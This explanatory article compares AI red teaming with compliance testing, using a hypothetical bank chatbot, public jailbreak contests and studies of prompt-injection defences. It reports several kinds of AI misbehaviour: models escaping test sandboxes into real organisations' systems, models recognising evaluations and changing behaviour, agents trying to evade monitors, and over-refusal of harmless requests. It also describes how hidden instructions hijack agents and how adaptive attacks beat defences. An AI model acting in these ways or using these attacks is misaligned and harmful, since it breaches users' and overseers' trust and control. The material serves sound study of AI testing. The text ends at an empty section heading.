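# AI red teaming and compliance testing: scope, rigour and purpose

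## What are AI red teaming and compliance testing?

AI red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI model or system. To discover flaws, harmful behaviour or ways to misuse the system, people, often with the help of software, act as an attacker or as a user who runs into problems by accident, and try to make it fail. Compliance testing checks whether a system, or the organisation behind it, meets requirements set in advance by a law, standard, contract or policy. Red teaming came to AI from the armed forces and computer security, while the vocabulary of compliance testing developed around the certification of manufactured goods. Much of the current debate over AI red teaming is about whether exercises called red teaming still discover anything, or mostly supply paperwork for regulators and customers.

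### One chatbot, five examinations

Suppose a bank puts a customer-service chatbot on its website. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes the replies. The chatbot can search the bank's help pages. Once a customer has logged in, it can also read that customer's recent payments and open a dispute over a card charge.

The bank first orders a penetration test, an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system within an agreed scope. One definition under *penetration testing* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security glossary describes assessors "typically working under specific constraints" as they try to defeat a system's security features. Here the testers have two weeks and may test the website, the login and the link to the account database, but not branch staff. They find a serious flaw, unrelated to the language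 model, that leaves a chat session open after logout, so the next person at a library computer can read the last customer's payments.

The next test is a benchmark, a fixed set of items scored the same way for every system. The bank's supplier gives the chatbot and a rival product the same thousand harmful requests, none of which concerns a payment dispute. The chatbot refuses 96% of them and the rival 91%. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on their work at Microsoft to explain that benchmarks make systems easy to compare, but measure notions of harm that already existed when someone compiled the dataset.

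Then the bank gives a red team a month and a loose brief to find ways the chatbot could hurt customers or the bank. One member sends a customer one cent, with an instruction to the chatbot in the payment reference. When the customer asks for a summary of her recent payments, the chatbot follows the instruction and shows her a link to a fake login page. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the same attack on an assistant that summarises email, where a scammer hides the instruction in a message and the model fails to separate the user's data from commands. Another member, without attacking the chatbot, writes as a man whose wife died last week and asks what to do about her card. The chatbot advises him to keep using it. Microsoft's team also plays distressed users, and its threat descriptions allow for people with no hostile intent who run into a failure by accident.

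An audit examines evidence against stated criteria and ends in a formal opinion. NIST's *audit* entry describes it as "systematic, independent and documented". The bank's policy requires a named manager to approve every change to the chatbot, and engineers to fix serious findings within thirty days. The auditor, who may never use the chatbot herself, samples the change records, looks up the red team's two findings in the ticket system and notes that one stayed open for 71 days.

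The compliance test checks the chatbot against a list of requirements. The chatbot must disclose that it is a machine, hand over to a person when a customer wants to complain, quote only the published interest rate, and give out no account data before login. The testers have scripts and a pass mark for each requirement. Under one of the definitions in NIST's *Test* entry, a test compares "actual with expected behavior", and here the list sets out the expected behaviour. The chatbot passes all forty scripts, and the bank gets its certificate.

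### A proof and a verdict

It would get the certificate even with the fake login link still working, because nothing on the list covers payment references. The testers did nothing wrong, since they were answering a different question from the red team's.

A red team conducts an open-ended search for failures that nobody has listed. One successful attempt shows that the system can fail in that way, even if thousands of other attempts found nothing. A search that finds no failures establishes much less. A compliance test checks whether the system meets each requirement on a fixed list and ends in a verdict on those requirements.

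The international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. Assessors collect results, review them against the requirements, decide whether they demonstrate fulfilment, and if so issue a statement confirming it. The requirements for an audit have to exist before the audit begins. ISO and IEC expressly leave the word "compliance" undefined, but everyday compliance testing follows much the same steps.

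No finite number of tests can confirm that a system meets a reasonable requirement such as "The chatbot must never reveal one customer's data to another", though a red team can show that it doesn't with a single transcript. A compliance test therefore has to use a criterion that can be completed, such as two hundred scripted attempts with no disclosure. How strongly a pass supports the original requirement depends on how well the scripts represent everything attackers will try, which the test doesn't measure.

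A harmful reply obtained by a red team shows that a failure is possible, but not how many customers would encounter it. Language models usually generate replies with some randomness, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the team may not know how likely the prompt is to produce a harmful reply again or why it worked, and that people can disagree over whether the reply was harmful. A single picture can't show a tendency, so when Microsoft's team wanted to know whether an image generator tended to draw secretaries as women and bosses as men, it sent each prompt fifty times and labelled the pictures by hand.

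### Threat model, coverage, judge, attack success rate

Four terms recur in almost every report on such tests.

A threat model describes who might attack or misuse a system, and with what aims, resources and access. For the chatbot, it might be a scammer with an ordinary account, no inside knowledge and a few hours to spend. An employee who can edit the help pages would call for a very different exercise. Microsoft's team records the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the impact, by deciding which outcomes would be harmful and then working backwards to how they could be brought about.

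Coverage is the share of the relevant ways to fail that an exercise has examined. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) take a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface" to be the main aim of existing practice, though they think the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. Coverage is hard to calculate because nobody has a complete list of the ways in which, for example, a bank's chatbot can fail. Anyone who had such a list could turn it into a compliance test and would no longer need a red team.

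The judge decides whether an attack succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain that the judge can be a person, a second language model or a few lines of code that search the reply for certain words. They compare the judge with a hypothetical oracle that always applies the success criteria correctly. If the criteria come from a company policy, the oracle would rule as an expert on that policy would. Actual judges only approximate the oracle. For example, a word-search judge that treats every reply without "I can't help with that" as a successful attack would wrongly count a harmless answer about opening hours as a success.

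The attack success rate is the fraction of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved, under a stated rule for counting attempts. The rule matters because allowing ten tries at each goal instead of one can raise the rate even if the chatbot is unchanged. The underlying concern is measurement validity, the extent to which a number measures what it is said to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming traditionally produced qualitative information, such as examples of weaknesses and successful attacks, and that people increasingly use it to produce rates and rank systems by them.

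### From war games to language models

The term is loose for historical reasons. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was using "red team" by the 1960s for the people who modelled Soviet behaviour. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Department of Defense set up formal red-team units, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in a plan. Red teaming in this tradition is mostly argument and doesn't require breaking into anything.

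Computer security made red teaming more hands-on. The US National Security Agency formed red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. NIST still defines a *red team* in the security sense, as an authorised group that emulates a potential adversary's attack on an organisation, partly to demonstrate what works for the defenders. Red teaming overlaps with penetration testing. Drawing on the security literature, Feffer and colleagues distinguish the two by their starting point. A red team models an adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary could use, while penetration testers look for holes in a particular system. In practice one team may do both. For example, Microsoft's AI red team found that an outdated video component could let an attacker reach internal resources behind an AI application, which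 is the kind of flaw penetration testers look for.

Microsoft founded that team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security holes and for inputs that fool older machine-learning models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within a year DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted a mass public red-teaming event. Feffer and colleagues examined that event along with exercises on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some exercises used hand-picked experts, others used crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, and some used language models set to attack themselves. One exercise led to the publication of 38,961 attacks, but for half of the exercises the public saw no specific examples of harmful behaviour. By October 2023, according to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023), the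 term had stretched to any programme that lets users look for prompts that produce bad outputs.

Automation widened the meaning of "red teaming" again. Microsoft's team had tested more than a hundred products by October 2024 and could no longer do everything by hand. Software that generates thousands of attacks and scores them with a second model closely resembles a benchmark, and Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that it blurs the line between red teaming and benchmarking. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the practice has become too narrow. They want red teams to question whether a system should exist at all and how an organisation will run it, but find that most current effort goes into attacking a finished model with prompts. Both points seem fair, since the term now includes more kinds of activity than it did in the armed forces, even though the typical exercise has a narrower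 scope.

### The definition of October 2023

The White House's *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to test an AI system for "flaws and vulnerabilities", often in controlled conditions and with the developers taking part. It added that dedicated red teams most often do this work, using adversarial methods to find problems such as discriminatory or otherwise harmful outputs, unforeseen or unwanted behaviour, limitations of the system, and risks from misuse.

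This definition is broader than the one used in security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* pointed out that the flaws need not concern security and the methods need not be adversarial. The order instructed NIST to write red-teaming guidelines within 270 days, and the law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) connected the definition to a reporting requirement for developers of certain powerful models.

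Feffer and colleagues listed the questions it left open. They asked which kinds of bad behaviour red teaming can realistically catch, how organisers should structure an exercise to find them, and who besides the developer should take part and with what resources. They also asked how teams should document, report and manage the risks they find, and whether red teaming is enough on its own or needs other evaluations alongside it. These questions reflected a doubt about whether anyone could build a regulatory requirement on a practice described so vaguely.

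President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any of this was settled, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In March 2026, NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still included the first sentence of the order's definition. Only the second sentence had mentioned adversarial methods, so the glossary's version would fit almost any organised search for defects.

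### Why people mix them up

Red teaming and compliance testing both produce a report of findings, and the same staff may write both reports with the same tools. One sentence of the 2023 order lists both resilience against misuse and compliance with federal law as results that testing should help achieve. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying existing safety measures as one use of red teaming, which amounts to checking a system against an expectation.

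One exercise can also serve both purposes. Kennedy and colleagues describe a public exercise that NIST and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran in the autumn of 2024 with 457 participants. The participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant get facts wrong and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers defined the violations beforehand, as in a compliance test, but let participants choose how to cause them, as in red teaming. At a follow-up event that October, some of the best performers attacked office software under six set categories of risk. They also assessed how useful the underlying NIST list of risks was as a framework. A pure compliance test would not include that assessment, because it takes the list as given.

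The bank could likewise make its red team's discovery about payment references line five of next year's compliance test, and show the red team's report to a regulator as evidence of care. But using the report as evidence can make weaknesses harder to discover. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. A product manager who expects a verdict that could delay the launch has a reason not to tell the red team about the payment-reference field.

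## What do red-teaming exercises cover, and what do they leave out?

Even if nobody can calculate an exercise's coverage, we can look at who did the testing, how long they had and what they attacked. In the exercises that developers have made public, these choices largely determined what the testers found.

### Six public exercises

When Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises, including those for Bing Chat and two Claude models, they found little agreement on what the work involved. Some organisations ran a single round of testing, while others ran several and used early findings to decide where to look next. One of Anthropic's exercises specifically investigated national security risks, but a broad brief to find "harmful" behaviour was more common. Organisers kept the brief broad because they knew they couldn't map everything that might go wrong with a model, and they hoped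 a varied group of testers would explore many different risks.

Testers with little time tended to cover a narrow range of harms. In the exercise on the first Claude model, some kept returning to the same type of harm because it was easy to produce. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and visitors to a live event could complete only one. A tester who wants a result in that time is more likely to get a model to insult someone than to work out whether it would help falsify a clinical trial. Feffer and colleagues conclude that risks which take longer to attack may have gone completely untested.

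Hand-picked experts had more time and computing power, and sometimes a version of the model without its safety guardrails. In two of the six accounts, red teaming went on for six or seven months before release. The experts went into more detail and gave priority to different risks, but a developer who picks experts in medicine and law has already decided to look for medical and legal problems. Tests that use language models to attack other models also miss some offensive replies, because the classifiers that pick them out are trained on existing datasets, which include only certain types.

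All six exercises found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seem to have missed, which is a good argument for doing them. None led the developer to withhold the model. The developers proposed or made various fixes, but often gave too little detail for an outsider to judge whether the fixes had dealt with the problem.

Leaving out examples, as happened in half of the cases, is partly defensible because examples can help attackers, and Anthropic considered its national-security findings too sensitive to release. It is harder to see why no developer published the full cost of its exercise. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to name the significant risks that a team knowingly left untested. Without such a list, readers can't tell whether the model withstood testing in an area or nobody tested it there.

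Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that six cases found through news stories and company reports can't show what is typical. All six also date from 2023 or earlier. But they show that an exercise can find many failures while examining only a small part of the risk.

### What researchers chose to attack

The same survey covers 104 research papers, which differ just as widely in method. In 42 of them, people worked with AI tools, for example to write test prompts, and in 20 they did everything by hand. Another 28 targeted a particular part of a model or its surroundings, such as a step in its training, and 14 used an algorithm that keeps altering a prompt until an attack succeeds. The assumed attacker also varies. In some papers it is a person who can only type prompts, and in others it is someone who can tamper with the training data or run searches that take a lot of computing power.

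Feffer and colleagues sorted the papers by the kind of risk they dealt with. They call a risk "dissentive" if people can disagree about whether the output is harmful, as with hate speech or a picture containing blood. A risk is "consentive" if everybody would want to prevent it in any context, as with the disclosure of private information. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive risks, 14 with both and two with neither.

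They regard this as misdirected effort, partly because work on disputed harms has made some models so cautious that they refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke. The count is useful, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion. People can disagree about the definition of hate speech and still agree that some of it does serious damage. A count of papers is also weak evidence of how companies spend their testing budgets. The imbalance does matter for a firm such as the bank, whose worst failure would be to show one customer's payments to another. It would find less help in the literature with preventing that than with preventing rude replies.

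### The model and everything around it

Most red teaming begins once there is a model to test. Majumdar and colleagues think that is too late, because decisions made before anyone writes code can cause AI systems to fail. They propose red-teaming the whole life of a system as well as the model itself. At the outset, red teams would ask whether the system should exist, who it might leave worse off, and what it must never do. During design, they would ask how the components might interact unexpectedly, whether users will rely on the system too much, and how it communicates uncertainty. Majumdar and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that most AI experts overlook insider threats and that most testing is conducted in English.

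The red team found that the bank's chatbot would obey an instruction hidden in a payment reference. By then the engineers could only add a filter and hope that it caught the next version of the trick. If someone had asked at the design stage why the chatbot should read text that any stranger can send it with a one-cent payment, the bank might have let it see only dates and amounts.

One finding spent 71 days in the ticket system, which is a different sort of failure that no prompt could have exposed. Majumdar and colleagues would also count this as part of the problem, because they think an organisation that doesn't track the findings, fix them and check the fixes has turned red teaming into "merely a performative exercise".

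A team that has to question the business case, the staff's incentives and the software, as well as the model, may do none of it well. Someone else could reasonably take on the early questions. But testing the model alone can't replace answering them, and the case for including at least the surrounding software is stronger now than when it rested mainly on analogies with computer security.

### Two flaws that looked harmless

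Much of the improvement comes from a July 2025 exercise in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. This product can use a web browser and a computer on a person's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws in an OpenAI agent. CAISI at first considered them useless to an attacker because the product's other protections seemed to block them. On further analysis, it found a way round those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which material that an agent reads while working takes control of what it does. The payment-reference trick is another example of agent hijacking. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker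 control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Neither half of CAISI's team was likely to find this alone. A test of the language model would have missed the software flaws, and conventional penetration testers might well have rated them as minor. VentureBeat reported that, before the launch, sixteen researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, and sixteen of those attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. That exercise was productive by its own standards, but there is no reason to expect people with that background to discover how to take over a browser session.

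The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar experience with OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It began testing them in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer, meeting with OpenAI roughly weekly. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that defeat the safeguards across many different requests, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI found the testing of the complete product especially useful. That testing uncovered configuration mistakes that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, a problem that training a better classifier would do little to fix.

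Almost all of this account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success. NIST confirmed that CAISI had helped OpenAI and Anthropic identify security problems, but referred readers to the companies' own posts for the details. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the 50% figure is based on. Still, one working attack is enough to show that two apparently harmless flaws can combine into a serious one. The exercise therefore supports Majumdar and colleagues' claim that red teams should examine the surrounding software, but it provides no evidence about their claims that red teams should also examine institutions and challenge a project before it starts.

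### One prompt and one refusal

A test can be too narrow even if the model is the right thing to test. Many safety tests consist of single harmful requests, each scored on whether the model refuses. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model did better on a set of tests that somebody built.

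Anthropic wants a safety evaluation to measure whether a reply makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. This includes replies to people who ask for something dangerous without meaning harm, such as someone who wants to know the right dose of a drug. By that definition, a refusal is only a rough and sometimes misleading proxy for safety. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's example of a model that refuses all conversations about suicide, which could get an excellent score while failing to direct anyone to human help. In biology and computer security, Anthropic wants a model to answer legitimate questions and withhold the operational details that would enable harm.

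Anthropic objects to testing with single prompts because, it says, people usually extract harmful information gradually. Business Standard describes one of the company's examples, in which a user pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question could seem kind, and only the whole conversation reveals a romance scam. Anthropic therefore has a second model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. If the tested model gives an inappropriate answer at any point, it fails the whole conversation.

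This criticism applies most directly to fixed tests and to automated red teaming that stops after one message, whereas a human tester will continue the conversation. Researchers had noticed this gap two years earlier. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), up to three expert attackers worked on each jailbreak in an ordinary chat interface, and they got past defences that the field had mostly tested with automated, single-message attacks.

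Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has something to gain from alarming results, published more recent figures from tests of fifteen flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Attack success rates across the models ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in longer conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* puts the sample at roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks.

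Some of that increase is expected because a conversation gives the attacker more chances to succeed. But the models' ranking also changed, so a buyer couldn't correct single-prompt scores by adding a fixed amount to each. Cisco's results suggest that a buyer who tests only with single prompts might choose the wrong model.

Developers have started to adjust. In its safety documentation for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing results from an older test set and use a harder one built from realistic multi-turn conversations. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers applying for its grants to count needless refusals as failures alongside harm. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December, also rewards models for answering harmless requests and checks whether their refusals survive common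 adversarial techniques. This is better than counting refusals alone, because a model can't score well by refusing everything. The index still works less well for messages from someone in crisis, where both a flat refusal and simple compliance would be wrong.

### When the test reaches real systems

Testing a chatbot normally produces nothing worse than an unpleasant transcript, but an agent that can run code and use a network may do damage during the test itself, as several did in the summer of 2026.

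On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability and reached the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Each case affected a different organisation. Anthropic found the cases only in this later review, so the original evaluations apparently did not check for this kind of failure.

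A penetration tester who strays outside the agreed scope breaks a contract and may break the law. An AI agent isn't bound by a contract, and a sentence in the test plan won't hold it back, so engineers have to enforce the scope through the network and the agent's permissions. The test environment therefore needs testing too. Someone has to attack its barriers before the agent does, and someone has to monitor what the agent does outside the task as well as whether it completes the task. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the models in the Hugging Face incident had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to access information about it.

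Better containment can make a test safer to run but less informative about ordinary use. Ryan reports that Anthropic hardened its environments, temporarily stopped many of the evaluations that give models internet access, and added live monitoring to the web-search tests that need a connection. These precautions are sensible, but a model cut off from the internet can't show what it would do with a connection, and many customers will give it one. Models may also find an artificial setting easier to recognise. Kumari describes Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour.

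Testing the safeguards around an agent separately can cover some of what red-teaming exercises leave out, and replaying past incidents does this without risking a break-in to anyone's servers. Business Standard reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable those systems.

### Is a narrow scope a fault?

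No red team can test everything, and practitioners say they choose a narrow scope deliberately. The best account of how to choose comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, who decide what to test by asking what a system can do and where people will use it.

Testing every model for every risk wastes money. A small model that can't read an encoded message can't follow a harmful instruction hidden in one, so there is little point in testing it for that weakness. It is also likely to have only rudimentary knowledge of biological weapons and may not need testing for that risk. Use matters as much as ability, since a model that summarises patient records can do far more damage than the same model helping someone write a short story. On this reasoning, a bank with a modest chatbot should skip the weapons tests and spend its testing time on payments.

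Microsoft's team also favours simple attacks, because it has found that they often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, or better, and real attackers are more likely to use them. The team got past one vision model's safeguards by placing written instructions over a picture, although the model usually refused the same requests when they were sent as text.

A narrow scope can also serve research. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for misaligned behaviour by agents, it used simulated high-stakes situations to catch behaviour that rarely shows up in ordinary testing before release. It added that no single team can explore every useful idea for an evaluation. Broader tests can be harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that moving from a model to a system and then to several interacting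 agents adds sources of variation at each step.

These are good reasons to limit the list of harms but much weaker reasons to test one component on its own, and Microsoft's team doesn't use them that way. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on a bare model may not work against the finished product, and that a team that ignores filters, databases and cloud services will probably miss important weaknesses. One of their operations went through three stages, from finding out which internal functions an application had to running code that extracted private user data. They study a few harms and follow each one through the whole system, much as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent.

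Even Microsoft's method depends on predicting which outcomes matter, which Bullwinkel and colleagues admit is often difficult. CAISI's specialists misjudged the two flaws at first, even though they knew about both. A team whose scope excluded anything that seemed unexploitable would have stopped investigating them, and would have had a good argument for prioritising other work.

The reply also overlooks that the time available often determines the scope, rather than the testers' judgement of the risks. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. It cut down its assessment to fit and then, NPR reports, received only four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Dave Kasten of the testing group Palisade Research said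 outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

A well-chosen scope can go out of date, too. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger models in one family were generally better at following instructions, which makes them more useful but may also make them easier to manipulate. If the bank's supplier replaces the chatbot's small model with a larger one, some of the tests that the red team rightly skipped will become worth running. The bank will only know which ones if somebody wrote down what the team left out and why.

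## What does it show when a red team finds nothing?

Suppose the bank's engineers fix the payment-reference flaw and ask the red team to try again. The team sends 300 one-cent payments, each with a hostile instruction in the reference field, and the chatbot obeys none of them. The bank would like to conclude that the problem is gone.

One transcript proved that the flaw existed. How much the 300 failed attacks show about the repair depends on who wrote the attacks and how varied they were.

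### Three hundred failures

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of working and no attempt affects another, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is almost zero if *p* is 5% but about 74% if *p* is 0.1%, so the test can barely distinguish a chatbot with the lower rate from a perfect one.

By convention, statisticians set the upper bound at the value of *p* that would produce a clean run 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound is about 1% per attempt. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. A chatbot with a failure rate above this bound would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the chatbot fails 1% of the time, or that there is a 95% chance that it fails less often.

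A 1% chance is small for one attempt, but a scammer can make a hundred attempts for a dollar. At 1% each, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To show that this scammer's chance is below 5%, the team would need about 5,800 failed attempts in a row instead of 300. Even though all 300 of the testers' attempts failed, a scammer who also made 300 could have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

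### When the arithmetic doesn't hold

Even these modest conclusions rest on four unsafe assumptions: that the attempts are independent, that they resemble those of real attackers, that the system stays the same after the test, and that the judge recognises a successful attack.

Testers who think of a promising trick usually try many versions of it. If the 300 payment references were thirty variations on each of ten ideas, and the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the team effectively has ten observations. Ten failed attempts give an upper bound of 26% for the chance that the next idea works. Successes also come in clusters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. A tester who never thought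 of that attack could have recorded hundreds of failures.

A judge that misses half of the successful attacks doubles the upper bound to 2%. A narrow definition of success can also cause testers to miss failures. In most scenarios of that contest, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. The most resistant models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, but met the concealment criteria in fewer than half of those cases. A customer can still lose money when the chatbot mentions the transfer.

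The result also applies only to the version of the chatbot that was tested. According to OpenAI safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company adjusted when its GPT-6.2 models refuse high-risk requests after it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Updates can also make a model more resistant to attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed stored attacks from their contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, though participants had written some of those attacks against the older model.

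It is harder to check whether the attempts resemble those of real attackers, partly because the testers' brief affects what they try. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one automated attacker 45 versions of its instructions and launched 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that included examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and those that defined the harm explicitly with lower ones. An organiser who defines every term may therefore see fewer attacks succeed against the same chatbot, though the effect on human testers could differ.

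A bigger difference separates testers who try known attacks from attackers who study the defence first.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured that difference for twelve published defences. Some defences add to or rearrange the model's instructions, and others train the model on known attacks, screen text with a separate classifier, or plant a hidden check that a hijacked model should fail. Most of the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but their tests mostly relied on fixed collections of old attacks or on general-purpose attack software run with little computing power.

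The new study used adaptive attacks, which the attacker changes in response to the defence, and assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power. For each defence, the researchers followed the original paper's test procedure, sometimes added benchmarks, and chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. They checked reported successes by hand because attack software can learn to raise its score without achieving anything.

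The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Against two defences that change the prompt, it rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. PIGuard, a classifier, was somewhat more resistant, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time.

Some of these systems had looked perfect. On one set of agent tasks, the study paired four models with seven defences or with none, and in 12 of the 32 pairings the fixed attack never worked. An adaptive search then broke between 47% and 89% of the scenarios. These are five of the twelve:

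| Model and defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, trusted text marked (Spotlighting) | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, classifier (Protect AI) | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, classifier (PIGuard) | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hidden second run (MELON) | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Part of the jump comes from the counting rule. The fixed attack was a single template, while the search could make up to 800 tries at each scenario and counted as a success if any one of them worked. The search also received the classifiers' confidence scores, which a scammer probably wouldn't see. Still, when the search succeeded, it typically took fewer than a hundred tries, which our scammer could manage.

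The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search software attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the software succeeded in 69%, but this compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the software, so a bank that hires two testers shouldn't expect to match the crowd.

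Most individual attempts by people failed. About 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini when it was set to medium reasoning and protected by one of the prompt-based defences. At that rate, a team that made 300 submissions would have a 55% chance of finding nothing. It could then truthfully report a clean result on a system that other people had already broken.

### Millions of attempts

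The largest samples come from contests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with UK AISI and several developers among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 60,000 times, eliciting every target behaviour from every model.

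Only about 3% of the attempts worked, even though somebody eventually broke every system. The researchers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and tested 19 models with them. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours after one try per behaviour, and the share approached 100% for most models after ten. A tester who stopped after one try would have recorded a clean result for at least 40% of the behaviours, and almost all of those results would have been misleading.

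Dziemian and colleagues describe the successor contest, which focused on instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, as in the payment-reference trick. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded for 13 of the 37 behaviours in the final count and failed for the other 24. Participants made about 12,000 attempts, which would be about 324 per behaviour if they had spread them evenly, though they didn't. Even 324 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of about 0.9%, well above the model's average of 0.5%. Any one of the 24 behaviours might therefore be no safer than the average.

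The contest also produced a clean result that we know is misleading. When the researchers replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, none worked on Opus 4.5. A tester with only those attacks would have found nothing wrong with Opus 4.5, even though participants broke it on 13 behaviours. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Old attacks are easy to rerun, but if they come from weaker systems, their failure is only weak evidence that a model is robust.

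The contest also favoured the attackers in some ways. Participants could read the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a real scammer would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in actual use. The models they tested have also since been replaced. Gray Swan has kept repeating the contest, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

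### When the model recognises the test

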